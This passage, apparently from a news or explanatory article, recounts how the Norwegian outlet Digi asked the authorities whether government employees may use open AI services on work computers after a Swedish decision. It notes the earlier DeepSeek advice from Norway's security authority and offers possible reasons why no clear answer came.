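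The Swedish decision led at least one Norwegian newspaper, Digi, to ask what its own government allowed. Jørgenrud wrote on 6 November that Digi had been asking the authorities since the end of October whether employees could use open AI services from their work computers, and had not yet received a clear answer. The delay is a little surprising, because Norway's security authority had given advice on DeepSeek soon after that chatbot became known in early 2025. The reason may be that each Norwegian authority decides for itself, as in Sweden, and no single office could answer for all of them, or that nobody had decided.
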